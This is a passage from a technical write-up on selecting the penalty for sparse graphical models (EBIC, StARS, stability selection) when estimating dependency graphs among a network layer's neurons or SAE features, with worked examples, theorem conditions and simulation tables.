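The refit matters because shrinkage lowers a penalised fit's likelihood below the maximum its graph allows, by an amount that depends on λ. The three-neuron example shows the effect with 250 samples, a sample covariance of 0.6 between A and C instead of the true 0.5, and γ = 0.5, so each edge adds 7.7 to the EBIC penalty. The table gives each graph's improvement in −2 loglik and its EBIC, both relative to the empty graph. The penalised columns use the most favourable λ on the path for each graph.

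| Graph | Improvement, refitted | EBIC, refitted | Improvement, penalised | EBIC, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True chain | 202.7 | −187.3 | 145.5 | −130.0 |
| False triangle | 205.2 | −182.1 | 205.2 | −182.0 |

After refitting, the false edge between A and C improves the fit by only 2.5, less than EBIC's penalty for an extra edge, so EBIC selects the chain. With penalised estimates, it selects the triangle by a wide margin. The chain appears only at λ above 0.447, where its two true edges are heavily shrunk, whereas the triangle appears at λ = 0.01, where there is almost no shrinkage. The triangle scores better because the smaller λ shrinks the true edges less, even though it also lets in the false edge. Setting γ to 0 or 1 does not change either selection.

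With many neurons, penalised scoring can also miss real edges. Suppose 500 samples contain one real pair with a sample correlation of 0.3, and the other 4,094 neurons are unrelated. After refitting, an edge between the pair improves the fit by 47, which exceeds the penalty for one edge even at γ = 1. The largest chance correlation will be about 0.23, so false edges start to enter once λ falls below that. At that point the real edge improves the penalised fit by only about 18, less than the penalty of 22.9 per edge at γ = 0.5. Lowering λ further would increase this improvement, but it would also add dozens of false edges, each with a penalty of 22.9. Penalised scoring therefore selects an empty graph.

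By default, the R package qgraph computes EBIC from the penalised precision matrices, in the function EBICglasso (*R/glasso_methods.R*). It takes its grid of penalties from another R package, huge. The "refit" option is off by default, and turning it on refits only the graph already selected. Another qgraph function, *ggmFit*, does refit by default, so a researcher can use it to score each edge set on the path as Foygel and Drton do.

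Other defaults in qgraph matter when samples are scarce. EBICglasso stops with an error if the covariance matrix has a negative eigenvalue. With fewer samples than neurons, thousands of eigenvalues are exactly zero in theory, and rounding error will almost certainly make some of them slightly negative. In the function's manual page, *EBICglasso*, Epskamp advises against such input because the fitting algorithm can hang. The function also has an optional threshold that guards against false edges by removing precision entries below log(p(p − 1)/2)/√n. This threshold is 0.26 for 25 questionnaire items and 500 respondents, but 0.71 for 4,096 neurons and 500 samples, which would remove nearly every entry.

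### How strong an edge has to be

Adding one edge to a graph and refitting improves −2 loglik by −n log(1 − r²), where r is the sample partial correlation of the pair. In simple cases r needs adjusting only for the neurons that are neighbours of both. Labouriau (2026), in *GraphInfer*, uses this in software that searches through decomposable graphs, which are graphs where every loop of four or more nodes has a shortcut edge across it. Setting the improvement equal to the charge gives the weakest partial correlation that earns an edge. For 4,096 neurons the thresholds are:

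| Samples | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 500 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

If all 4,096 neurons were unrelated and a researcher tested each pair separately against the thresholds for 500 samples, an average of about 106,000 pairs would pass at γ = 0, 15 at γ = 0.5 and 0.003 at γ = 1. Ordinary BIC, which is the γ = 0 case, is therefore useless at this scale. Raising γ from 0.5 to 1 removes the last few false edges but also discards every true edge with a strength between 0.21 and 0.28.

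A larger dictionary raises the threshold only slightly, to 0.24 with 131,072 features and 500 samples at γ = 0.5. But the number of feature pairs grows about a thousandfold, so the expected number of chance edges rises from 15 to about 420.

EBIC compares whole graphs along the path, so the per-edge thresholds in the table are a simplification. A strong edge can offset the penalty for weak ones that enter with it. If a small decrease in λ adds one real edge that improves the fit by 60 and two false edges that improve it by 10 each, the total improvement of 80 exceeds the penalty of 69 at γ = 0.5, so all three enter. With a third such false edge, the improvement would be 90 and the penalty 91, so EBIC would reject all four, including the real one. The selected graph can therefore include edges that fall below the threshold in the table and omit edges that exceed it.

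Conditioning also makes chance improvements larger. The figures above use the usual chi-squared approximation, but Labouriau gives the exact distribution, which depends on the number of neurons involved. If every test adjusted for 48 other neurons, about 47 unrelated pairs would pass at γ = 0.5 instead of 15. The approximation is least accurate in small samples. In Labouriau's example with data on 50 US states, the p-value is 0.017 under the exact distribution and 0.011 under the approximation.

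In the formula, n is the number of independent samples. Counting dependent tokens as independent exaggerates every improvement in fit but barely changes the penalty per edge.

### What the theorem for Gaussian graphs covers

In their 2010 paper, Foygel and Drton prove that, as n grows, the probability that the true graph has the lowest EBIC approaches 1. The comparison is with all decomposable graphs of at most q edges. Let Λ be the largest eigenvalue of the precision matrix and θ, as before, its smallest non-zero off-diagonal entry in absolute value. The conditions are:

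- The samples are independent and Gaussian.
- The true graph is decomposable and has at most q edges.
- The product of Λ and the largest variance of any neuron stays bounded.
- p grows no faster than a fixed power of n, written n^κ, and γ exceeds 1 − 1/(4κ).
- (p + 2q) log p · Λ²/θ² becomes negligible compared with n.

The condition on γ sets a minimum penalty per edge. With κ = log p / log n, it requires the penalty, log n + 4γ log p, to exceed 4 log p. A useless edge improves the fit by more than c with a probability of roughly e^(−c/2), which is 1/p² when c is 4 log p. Since there are about p²/2 pairs of neurons, any lower penalty would let the expected number of chance edges grow with p. The penalty is always high enough at γ = 1, but at γ = 0.5, the default in qgraph, it is high enough only if n exceeds p², which for 4,096 neurons means 16.8 million samples. It is too low at n = 500,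 which is why 15 chance edges are expected there.

When n is far below p, the theorem gives no guarantee at any value of γ, because its last condition cannot hold. Λ is always more than twice θ, so the condition requires (p + 2q) log p to be much smaller than n, which requires fewer neurons than samples. The p appears because the precision matrix has p diagonal entries to estimate even when the graph has no edges. For 4,096 neurons, p log p alone is about 34,000, so n would have to be much larger than that.

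Foygel and Drton also give a finite-sample version of the theorem, with explicit constants. With 4,096 neurons, q = 20,000, Λ = 2 and θ = 0.1, it would require at least 470 billion samples. They call these implications extremely conservative, and their simulations give good results under much weaker conditions, although always with fewer variables than samples. The figure is so large mostly because of the proof technique, but nobody can cite the theorem to support an actual activation graph.

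The restriction to decomposable graphs is probably less serious, even though a layer's true graph is likely to violate it. A single ring of four neurons with no diagonal edge is a violation, and the true graph is likely to contain many. The proof needs the restriction because the exact distribution of the likelihood improvement is known only for decomposable graphs. But Foygel and Drton conjectured in 2011 that the result holds without it. They cite a related result by Gao and colleagues that does not need the restriction, for graphs fitted with the SCAD penalty.

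The theorem guarantees that EBIC picks the true graph if that graph is among the candidates, which come from the graphical lasso. A guarantee for the whole procedure therefore also requires the lasso's conditions, including incoherence. Those conditions can hold when n is well below p, so the lasso path may include the true graph in that regime, but no theorem shows that EBIC will pick it.

### Scoring one neuron's neighbours at a time

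Guarantees for p above n do exist for the nodewise lasso, where EBIC chooses a separate penalty for each neuron's regression. For a candidate set of k neighbours the score is

n log(RSS/n) + k log n + 2γk log p

where RSS is the residual sum of squares after an ordinary regression on those k neighbours. The last term has a 2 where the graph formula has a 4, because there are only about p^k sets of k neighbours. At the same γ the extra charge is therefore half as large, and Barber and Drton suggest roughly doubling γ to compensate. The difference is considerable. With 500 samples and 4,096 unrelated neurons, single tests at the nodewise price for γ = 0.5 would pass about 1,200 pairs, against 15 at the graph price.

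Each regression estimates only a few coefficients, so the p diagonal entries are no longer an obstacle. According to Luo and Chen, the original result of Chen and Chen holds when p grows as any fixed power of n and the number of true predictors is fixed. Luo and Chen allow p to grow almost exponentially with n, and they also allow the number of true predictors, s, to grow. They mainly require that s log p is small compared with n, that every true coefficient is large compared with √(s log p / n), and that the search considers only sets of predictors no larger than a fixed multiple of s. For fixed s, γ must exceed 1 − log n/(2 log p), which is 0.63 for 500 samples and 4,096 neurons.

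The condition on the coefficients is hard to meet in practice. For a neuron with ten neighbours and 500 samples, √(s log p / n) is 0.41. If the neighbours were uncorrelated and all columns standardised, ten coefficients of that size would explain 166% of the neuron's variance, which is impossible. With 1,000 samples, the value is 0.29 and the ten coefficients would explain 83%. The theorem is asymptotic and gives no cut-off for n, but a few hundred samples are clearly far from the limit it describes.

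A graph is correct only if all p regressions are right at once. Foygel and Drton (2011) prove such a result for Ising models, the on/off models that Bhalla and colleagues fitted to SAE features. The result allows p to exceed n as long as log p is small compared with n. It requires that each node have at most a fixed number of neighbours, that the parameters stay bounded, and that the weakest true coupling be large compared with √(log(np)/n), which is 0.17 for 500 samples and 4,096 features. It also requires γ to exceed 2 − log n/(2 log p), which is 1.63 for the same numbers and above the usual range of 0 to 1. This is again equivalent to a penalty of more than 4 log p per edge.

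Their general regression theorem covers Gaussian activations only if the noise variance is known, which it is not for a real layer. Luo and Chen's score estimates the variance, but their theorem covers only a single regression.

Barber and Drton, the same pair as Foygel and Drton, later sharpened the result for binary variables. They allow q, the maximum number of neighbours, to grow, and show that the nodewise method succeeds once n exceeds a constant times q³ log p. With the constant set to 1, that means about 1,040 samples for 4,096 features with at most 5 neighbours each, and about 8,300 with at most 10. Of all the guarantees for EBIC, this one comes closest to covering SAE features with scarce prompts, but it still assumes that the on/off patterns follow an Ising model and that the samples are independent.

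These results all concern how EBIC scores the candidates, not whether the lasso produces the right ones. In the earlier near-duplicate example, no λ selects A's true neighbours, B and C, without also selecting the near-copy D. If the sample correlations match the true ones, nodewise EBIC at γ = 0.5 with p = 4,096 selects C and D when there are fewer than about 670 samples, and B, C and D when there are more. The edge from A to D is false in both cases, and no γ removes it without losing a true neighbour.

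### Empty graphs and runaway graphs

In small samples, EBIC can return an empty graph even when the neurons are far from independent. With 100 samples and γ = 0.5, a lone edge between two of 4,096 neurons needs a partial correlation of 0.44. EBIC is especially likely to miss dependence that is spread over many neighbours. Suppose 50 uncorrelated, equally important neurons together explain half the variance of another neuron. With 500 samples and γ = 0.5, including all 50 improves the nodewise fit by 347 but adds 727 to the penalty. Smaller subsets improve the fit even less per neighbour, so EBIC selects no neighbours for that neuron. An empty graph is therefore evidence against strong, concentrated dependences, but not much evidence against weak or diffuse ones. When qgraph selects an empty network, it prints a message suggesting a different γ or a narrower range of penalties.

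The opposite failure occurs at the dense end of the path. Labouriau notes that in a decomposable graph the unpenalised estimate exists only if n exceeds the size of every clique (a group of neurons all joined to one another). With 500 samples, the refitted likelihood of a candidate graph containing a clique of 500 neurons therefore grows without limit. The penalty for the edges is finite, so EBIC falls to minus infinity. Because lower scores are better, EBIC then selects the worst graph on the path.

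EBIC's behaviour changes abruptly when the number of neurons reaches the number of samples. For 499 unrelated neurons and 500 samples, joining every pair improves the fit by about 250,000 but adds a penalty of 2.8 million at γ = 0.5, so EBIC rejects the full graph. With 500 neurons, the improvement is unlimited. The nodewise version has the same flaw, because 499 predictors fit 500 samples perfectly and the log of a zero residual is minus infinity. Raising γ does not help in either case. Scoring with the penalised likelihood only delays the problem, since that likelihood also grows without limit as λ approaches zero, while the EBIC penalty can never exceed its value for the full graph.

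Every theorem above avoids this by limiting the size of the graphs or neighbourhoods being compared. In software, the limit is usually the smallest penalty on the path. qgraph stops at a hundredth of the largest penalty by default, and *EBICglasso.qgraph*, the version in the R package EGAnet, stops at a tenth. If the strongest correlation in a layer is 0.9, these limits are 0.009 and 0.09. With 500 samples, about 84% of unrelated pairs have sample correlations above 0.009 in absolute value by chance, and about 4% (some 370,000 pairs among 4,096 neurons) exceed 0.09. Both paths can therefore include penalties small enough to admit many spurious edges.

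A direct cap on the number of neighbours is safer. In their simulations, Luo and Chen first screened the predictors down to half the number of samples, then applied EBIC only to those that remained. Plotting the score against λ also helps. A minimum in the middle of the path reflects a balance between fit and penalty, but if the score is lowest at the smallest λ, the selected graph depends on where the path was stopped. In that case, qgraph warns that the assumption of sparsity might be wrong. With fewer samples than neurons, the cause may instead be that the likelihood grows without bound as λ approaches zero.

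## How StARS and stability selection use subsamples

StARS chooses λ from graphs fitted to subsamples, without using the likelihood. *Stability Approach to Regularization Selection (StARS) for High Dimensional Graphical Models* (Liu, Roeder and Wasserman, 2010) describes the rule as using the least regularisation that still makes the graph sparse and replicable. Stability selection, an older method, also fits graphs to subsamples, but uses them to decide which individual edges to keep.

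### The StARS procedure

1. Draw N random subsamples of b samples each, without replacement.
2. Fit a graph to every subsample at every λ on a grid.
3. For each pair of neurons and each λ, compute θ, the share of the N graphs that contain the edge.
4. Compute 2θ(1 − θ), the probability that two such graphs disagree about the pair. It is 0 if the graphs all agree and at most 0.5.
5. Average this over all p(p − 1)/2 pairs to get the instability at that λ.
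6. Replace the instability at each λ with the highest value found at that λ or any larger one.
7. Choose the smallest λ at which the corrected instability is no more than β, which is 0.05 by default.

Suppose there are five neurons, and so ten pairs, and 20 subsamples. The table gives the number of subsample graphs that contain each edge.

| Pair | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
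| A–B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B–C | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| C–D | 2 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| D–E | 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| A–E | 0 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| Each of the other five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Instability | 0.036 | 0.042 | 0.102 | 0 |
| Corrected instability | 0.036 | 0.042 | 0.102 | 0.102 |

At λ = 0.3, C–D has θ = 0.8 and adds 0.32, D–E has θ = 0.05 and adds 0.095, and the other pairs add nothing. Dividing the total, 0.415, by ten gives an instability of 0.042. StARS chooses this λ because the instability at the next smaller λ exceeds 0.05. At λ = 0.01 every subsample gives the full graph, so the instability is zero, but the correction in step 6 prevents StARS from choosing that λ.

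*Generalized Stability Approach for Regularized Graphical Models* (Müller, Bonneau and Kurtz, 2016) defines instability as twice the value above, so its standard setting of 0.1 is the same as β = 0.05 here. Entering 0.05 under that definition would halve the instability allowed.

### The size and number of subsamples

Liu and colleagues recommend a subsample size of b = 10√n, rounded down, which gives 223 for 500 samples and 1,000 for 10,000. A larger b helps each graph include the true edges, but it also makes the subsamples less independent and the instability estimate less reliable. The formula fails for 100 samples or fewer because b would be at least n, so every subsample would be the whole dataset and the instability would be zero at every λ.

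When StARS draws subsamples of size 10√n from n samples, any two subsamples share about 100 samples on average, whatever n is. That is 10% of each subsample when n is 10,000, but 45% when n is 500. This overlap makes the graphs estimated from the subsamples agree more than graphs estimated from separate datasets would.

The drawback is that each graph uses only part of the data. By the earlier rule that a precision entry of size t needs about log p / t² samples, the smallest detectable entry among 4,096 neurons rises from 0.13 with 500 samples to 0.19 with 223. In an example from Müller and colleagues with 4,000 variables, StARS would use 447 of 2,000 samples. At λ = 0.08, the graph estimated from all 2,000 samples recovered 81% of the true edges and falsely joined 0.03% of the unconnected pairs. At the same λ, the graph from 447 samples recovered 60% of the true edges and falsely joined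 6.8% of the unconnected pairs, adding more than half a million false edges.

Refitting at the chosen λ on all the data can recover some of this loss. *Data Shared Neighbourhood Selection for multi-condition network inference* (2026) does this in a version of StARS with two penalties. The refitted graph is usually sparser than the subsample graphs, because chance correlations shrink as samples are added while λ stays the same.

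The measured instability also depends on the number of subsamples. With N subsamples, it is on average 1 − 1/N times the true rate of disagreement between two subsamples, so it is half the true rate with two subsamples and 95% of it with 20, the default in the R package huge. Müller and colleagues use this to save time in bounded StARS, which first fits the whole path to only two subsamples. The low instability estimate from these two gives a lower limit for λ, and the average number of edges gives an upper limit. The remaining subsamples then need fitting only between those limits. On the 4,000-variable problem with 100 subsamples, this cut the time on one machine from about a week to under 11 hours.

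### What the theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the graph fitted to b samples at the chosen λ contains every true edge with probability approaching 1. They make two main assumptions:

- **A1.** The grid includes a penalty λ₀ such that, for large enough n, the expected instability is at most β/2 at λ₀ and at every larger penalty.
- **A2.** At λ₀ and every smaller penalty on the grid, the graph fitted to b samples contains all the true edges with probability approaching 1.

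The result also requires that b = 10√n, that the number of penalties grows no faster than a power of n, and that p grows no faster than exp(n^c) for some c below 1/2. With enough data, the measured instability is close to its expected value, so by A1 it is below β at λ₀. StARS therefore chooses λ₀ or a smaller penalty, and the conclusion follows from A2.

Most of the difficulty is in A2, which assumes that the fitting method can find every true edge from b samples. In the earlier near-duplicate example, the nodewise lasso misses the true edge A–B until λ falls below 0.071, even with unlimited data. A2 would therefore require λ₀ below 0.071, where A1 may fail.

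The theorem doesn't limit false edges, so even a full graph would satisfy its conclusion, since it contains every true edge. Liu and colleagues say they prefer to "overselect" because, in their gene studies, later experiments can screen out a false edge, but an omitted one is hard to rediscover. *DROP* (2026), a paper on estimating several related graphs, describes StARS as effectively controlling the false discovery rate, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

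Nor does the proof say anything useful about a few hundred samples. It starts from a bound on the gap between measured and expected instability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is no more than

√(18b(log K + 4 log p + log(1/δ)) / n)

at all K penalties on the grid. For 500 samples, b = 223, 4,096 neurons, 30 penalties and δ = 0.05, this is about 18, although instability cannot exceed 0.5. The bound falls below 0.5 at about 800 million samples. It falls below 0.025, the accuracy that the proof needs when β is 0.05, at about 130 trillion.

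The missing guarantee does not mean that StARS fails, because the bound is very conservative. The proof counts the pairs twice and overstates how fast 2θ(1 − θ) can change with θ. Correcting both reduces the figure from 18 to about 4.5. The bound also treats 500 samples as little more than two independent subsamples, and it does not account for errors partly cancelling in an average over millions of pairs. Müller and colleagues found that 20 or more subsamples gave smooth instability curves on the simulated examples from the original paper.

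### The problem with averaging over all pairs

The averaging in step 5 is a more serious problem. Suppose the five-neuron dataset gains two neurons that never have an edge. The number of pairs rises from 10 to 21, so the instability at λ = 0.2 falls from 0.102 to 0.048. The corrected instability at λ = 0.01 also falls to 0.048, so StARS now chooses λ = 0.01 and joins every pair of the original five neurons, although their data haven't changed.

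With 4,096 neurons there are 8,386,560 pairs, so β = 0.05 allows a total disagreement of about 419,000. An edge that appears in half the subsamples adds 0.5 to that total. StARS could therefore accept about 839,000 such edges, or about 410 per neuron.

The default threshold of 0.05 also imposes a minimum number of edges. For a given average number of edges, instability is highest when every pair is equally likely to be joined. If the subsample graphs join a share s of all pairs on average, instability is therefore at most 2s(1 − s), which is below 0.05 whenever s is below 2.57%. So for any data, StARS keeps lowering λ until the subsample graphs reach at least that density, unless the grid of penalties ends first.

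| Neurons | Possible edges | Minimum edges in an average subsample graph | Minimum per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 127 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 12,800 | 26 |
| 4,096 | 8,386,560 | 215,000 | 105 |
| 14,336 | 102,753,280 | 2,640,000 | 368 |

The minimum does little harm with 100 variables, the largest number in Liu and colleagues' simulations. But with 4,096 neurons and 20,000 true edges, more than 90% of the edges in the average subsample graph would be false.

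Refitting on all the data removes many of these edges, but not enough. If 4,096 neurons were all unrelated and n were 500, StARS would choose a λ of about 0.15, and refitting on the full data would give roughly 7,000 to 9,000 edges, all false. By comparison, only about 15 unrelated pairs would pass EBIC's single-edge threshold at γ = 0.5.

A smaller β would help, but choosing it requires a guess about the number of true edges. For example, for StARS to stop at 20,000 edges among 4,096 neurons, β would have to be about 0.005. Müller and colleagues also doubt that any single β suits every graph, because the stability of edges depends on the graph's unknown structure.

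Another solution is to correct for the number of edges. For lasso regression, *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* (2024) uses a stability measure that compares the observed variation with the variation expected from picking the same number of variables at random. A graph of unrelated neurons would score close to zero on such a measure, however sparse it was. The paper proposes using the smallest λ at which the measure exceeds 0.75, but notes that in some datasets no λ does.

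### Stability of small subgraphs

Müller and colleagues extend StARS from single edges to graphlets, the patterns of edges among small groups of nodes. For each subsample graph, they count how often each node occupies each of 11 positions in graphlets of up to four nodes, such as the centre of a star or the end of a chain. They summarise the graph by the 55 pairwise rank correlations between these counts across nodes. Graphlet instability is the average Euclidean distance between these summaries over all pairs of subsamples.

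G-StARS chooses the λ with the lowest graphlet instability between the two limits from bounded StARS. In the G-StARS paper's simulations, it recovered graphs better than StARS, mainly by finding more of the true edges. But it does not solve the averaging problem. The upper limit for λ is the point where the average density reaches about 2.57%, so every λ that G-StARS considers gives subsample graphs that are at least that dense on average.

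One of their examples shows that the default can also be too strict. The true graph had 40 nodes, including two hubs with 19 weakly connected neighbours each. Even with 4,000 samples, ordinary StARS chose a graph that was too sparse. The true graph appeared at a λ where instability was about 0.25 by Liu and colleagues' definition, five times the usual limit. Weak true edges can appear and disappear between subsamples, as false ones do.

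### How stability selection limits false edges

In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) draw about 100 random half-samples and fit a graph to each at a given λ. They keep every edge that appears in at least a share π of these graphs, with π usually between 0.6 and 0.9. In the five-neuron example, π = 0.9 would keep A–B and B–C at λ = 0.3. At λ = 0.2 it would also keep C–D but still reject D–E and A–E. The resulting edges may not match the graph at any single λ.

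The method comes with a limit on the expected number of false edges:

E[false edges] ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)M)

Here q is the expected number of edges in a half-sample graph and M is the number of pairs of neurons. (If the researcher tries a range of penalties, q counts every edge that appears at any of them.) The bound follows in four steps:

1. A pair with no true edge gets one in a half-sample with probability at most q/M.
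2. Two halves with no samples in common are independent, so the probability that both contain this false edge is at most (q/M)².
3. If an edge appears in a share π of half-samples, both halves must contain it in at least a share 2π − 1 of the possible splits. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most (q/M)²/(2π − 1).
4. Adding this up over at most M pairs gives the bound.

Step 1 assumes that the fitting method does no worse than random guessing, which is easy to accept. It also assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping the labels of unconnected pairs would not change the joint probabilities of selecting them. In particular, every unconnected pair must be equally likely to get a false edge. This is unlikely to hold in a real graph, because two neighbours of the same hub are correlated while two neurons in separate components are not. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge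 that the exchangeability assumption is stronger than one would wish.

For 4,096 neurons, π = 0.9 and at most 10 expected false edges, the bound allows about 8,190 edges per half-sample graph, so the researcher sets λ to give that number. Since each edge kept must appear in at least 90% of the half-sample graphs, the final graph can have at most about 9,100 edges on average. If the true graph had 20,000 edges, average recall could be no higher than about 46%.

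The bound is often very loose, and Melikechi and Miller (2024), in *Integrated path stability selection*, observe that stability selection often selects very few variables as a result. They derive bounds that are orders of magnitude tighter by integrating selection frequencies over a range of penalties instead of taking their maximum. With 500 samples of 4,096 unrelated neurons, 8,190 edges per half-sample corresponds to a λ of about 0.21. A pair would need a correlation of about 0.26 in the full data to appear in 90% of half-samples. About 0.03 such pairs are expected, whereas the bound is 10. This correlation cut-off lies between the EBIC thresholds of 0.21 at γ = 0.5 and 0.28 at γ = 1.

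Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, remove both assumptions. They randomly split the data in half 50 times and use both halves each time, and their version of the bound holds for any fitting method. However, it limits the number of selected edges with a low selection probability, usually defined as at most q/M, instead of the number of false edges. It therefore doesn't cover a false edge that is selected in nearly every half-sample. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) describes this as the drawback of dropping the assumptions.

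Shah and Samworth also tighten the bound by assuming that, for each low-probability edge, the share of splits in which both halves select it has a single-peaked distribution. Under this assumption, the limit in the 4,096-neuron example rises from 8,190 to about 13,900 edges per half-sample.

How well the original bound holds depends on the data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann applied it to 160 genes, allowing at most 30 expected false edges among 12,720 possible edges. When they shuffled each gene's values independently, so that the true graph was empty, the method selected very few edges or none. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) tested regression methods with the bound set to one false selection. The average number of false selections was below 0.01 for three types of predictor data but 12.95 for another.

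### Different aims, and automatic calibration

Liu and colleagues describe the two methods as having opposite goals. StARS is meant to select a graph that contains the true graph, while stability selection is meant to select one contained in it. With 4,096 neurons, the average StARS subsample graph has at least 215,000 edges at the default setting, while stability selection with at most 10 expected false edges allows about 8,190. StARS can suit a researcher who wants a list of candidate edges and can test them easily. Stability selection is the better of the two for claims about particular edges.

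The same fitted graphs could in principle be used for both StARS and stability selection, because *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard, 2014) extends the theory of stability selection from half-samples to subsamples of any size. At a minimum, anyone who runs StARS could report the frequency of every edge with the graph, since StARS already computes it.

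Stability selection still requires choices of λ and π. Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that the results varied little with either, and in the gene example the selected graph barely changed over most of the path when they adjusted π to keep the bound at 30. Bodinier, Filippi and colleagues (2021), in *Automated calibration for stability selection in penalised regression and graphical models*, choose both from the data. They sort the pairs into three groups:

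- stably selected, with an edge in at least a share π of the subsamples
- stably excluded, with an edge in at most a share 1 − π
- unstable, with anything in between

The method then calculates how likely this sorting would be if every pair had the same chance of an edge in each subsample. The stability score is the negative logarithm of that probability, and the method picks the λ and π with the highest score.

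For the five-neuron example with π = 0.9, the stability scores are about 61 at λ = 0.4, 58 at λ = 0.3 and 65 at λ = 0.2. StARS rejects λ = 0.2 because the edges D–E and A–E are unstable there. The stability score is still highest there because three edges are stable, and stability selection drops the two unstable ones anyway.

The score is calculated as if the subsamples were independent and the pairs were independent of one another. Neither is true, so the score alone gives no error guarantee. Bodinier and colleagues let the user add a guarantee by restricting the search to combinations of λ and π that satisfy one of the bounds above. Their computation took 8 hours for 1,000 variables and 500 samples, which suggests that 4,096 neurons would need many machines or a faster solver.

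### Why a reproducible edge can still be wrong

Subsamples come from the same dataset, so chance correlations in that dataset tend to recur in them. Among 4,096 unrelated neurons and 500 samples, the largest chance correlation is about 0.23. In subsamples of 223, that pair's correlation varies around the same value, so at λ = 0.15 its edge appears in about 95% of them. The edge would probably not appear in a new dataset. A high selection frequency is therefore weak evidence for an edge unless λ is large. In half-samples with λ = 0.21, the same edge would appear only about 70% of the time, and stability selection with π = 0.9 would reject it.

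A larger dataset reduces such accidents, but it does not remove bias in the fitting method. In the near-duplicate example, the nodewise lasso replaces A's true neighbour B with the near-copy D over most of the range of λ. At those penalties, as the sample size grows, the false edge A–D appears in almost every subsample and the true edge A–B in almost none. Both pairs then have an instability close to zero, so StARS does not detect the error and stability selection keeps the false edge.

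Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2026), in *2D Stability Selection*, show that this can happen with little data too. They simulated a regression with 100 samples and 1,000 predictors, five of which were relevant. Ten irrelevant predictors were correlated with the relevant ones strongly enough to violate the incoherence condition. Over 100 half-samples, the lasso selected these ten 47% of the time on average and the four weaker relevant predictors 56% of the time. A cut-off on selection frequency could hardly separate the two groups. Nouraie et al. explain that resampling changes which observations the lasso uses, but not the correlations between the variables.

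Meinshausen and Bühlmann's randomised lasso can help by changing the fit itself, increasing each variable's penalty by a random factor in every run. In their example, the ordinary lasso always selects an irrelevant third variable along with two relevant ones. The randomised lasso still selects the relevant pair almost every time, but selects the third variable much less often. They prove that it can recover the right variables without the incoherence condition. The proof instead requires that no small group of columns is close to linearly dependent, which is also harder to satisfy when there are near-duplicates.

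Nouraie and colleagues add random noise to the activations before each fit. A moderate amount reduced the selection frequency of the ten irrelevant predictors from 47% to 9%, but a large amount also removed the relevant ones. On average, the noise acts like a ridge penalty, which grows with the squared size of the coefficients. In their simulations, an elastic net, which combines the lasso with such a penalty, excluded the irrelevant predictors without added noise. They warn that the same change can make selection worse in other designs.

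Near-duplicates can also make a real dependence look unstable. If D is a near-copy of B and has no separate link to C, the estimated graph will connect A to B in some subsamples and A to D in others. Both edges may appear in fewer than 90% of subsamples, even if A is connected to B or D in every one. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest counting how often at least one member of a related set is selected. For SAE features, a researcher could group near-duplicates first and report how often A is connected to the group.

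Other errors come from the data and the model, and these also recur across subsamples. In the original three-neuron chain, leaving out column B creates an edge between A and C. With 500 samples, that edge would appear in nearly every subsample at λ = 0.15.

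## How the rules perform when the true graph is known

In a simulation the researcher chooses the true graph, so every reported edge can be checked against it. Most published simulations have more samples than variables, and few have more than several hundred variables. Their results include recall, the false discovery rate (FDR) and often F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, the share of reported edges that are true. It is 1 for a perfect graph and close to 0 when either recall or precision is close to 0.

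### At least as many samples as variables

Foygel and Drton tested EBIC on two graphs, a chain and a double chain. In the chain, each variable is joined to the next with an absolute partial correlation of 0.3. In the double chain, each variable is joined to the next two, with absolute partial correlations of 0.2 and 0.1. The sample size ranged from 100 to 800, and the number of variables grew from 10 to at most about 98. They compared EBIC at γ = 0, 0.5 and 1 with 100-fold cross-validation, running 100 trials per setting.

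On the chain, all three values of γ found nearly every true edge in the larger samples, but γ = 0 also added false ones because its penalty per edge is smaller. With 800 samples and 98 variables, the chain has 97 true edges, and about 45 unrelated pairs would pass a single-edge test at γ = 0, compared with fewer than one at γ = 0.5. Cross-validation found slightly more true edges in small samples, but its false discovery rate kept growing with the number of variables.

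The double chain was harder, and recall fell as γ rose. The weakest partial correlation that earns an edge shows which edges were at risk:

| Samples and variables | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 100, p = 10 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| n = 800, p = 98 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

With 100 samples, even the stronger edges fall below EBIC's threshold for inclusion at every γ. With 800, the stronger edges meet it at γ = 0.5 but most of the weaker ones don't, which should limit recall to about half. Foygel and Drton judged γ = 0.5 a good compromise in these simulations but did not settle which value is best in general.

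Liu and colleagues compared StARS with BIC, AIC (a similar score that adds only 2 per parameter) and 10-fold cross-validation. Their neighbourhood graph joins points that lie close together in a square. Each point has at most four neighbours, and each edge has a strength of 0.245. Their hub graph consists of separate stars, each with one hub and 19 other nodes. The table shows FDR / recall in per cent, converted from their averages over 100 repetitions. "Best λ" is the penalty that someone who knew the true graph would pick.

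| Method | Neighbourhood, n = 800, p = 40 | Neighbourhood, n = 400, p = 100 | Hub, n = 800, p = 40 | Hub, n = 400, p = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best λ | 8 / 91 | 25 / 80 | 2 / 100 | 10 / 100 |
| StARS | 28 / 95 | 36 / 87 | 56 / 100 | 54 / 100 |
| BIC | 3 / 99 | 82 / 100 | 51 / 100 | 78 / 100 |
| AIC | 13 / 100 | 87 / 100 | 75 / 100 | 83 / 100 |
| Cross-validation | 86 / 100 | 86 / 100 | 76 / 100 | 84 / 100 |

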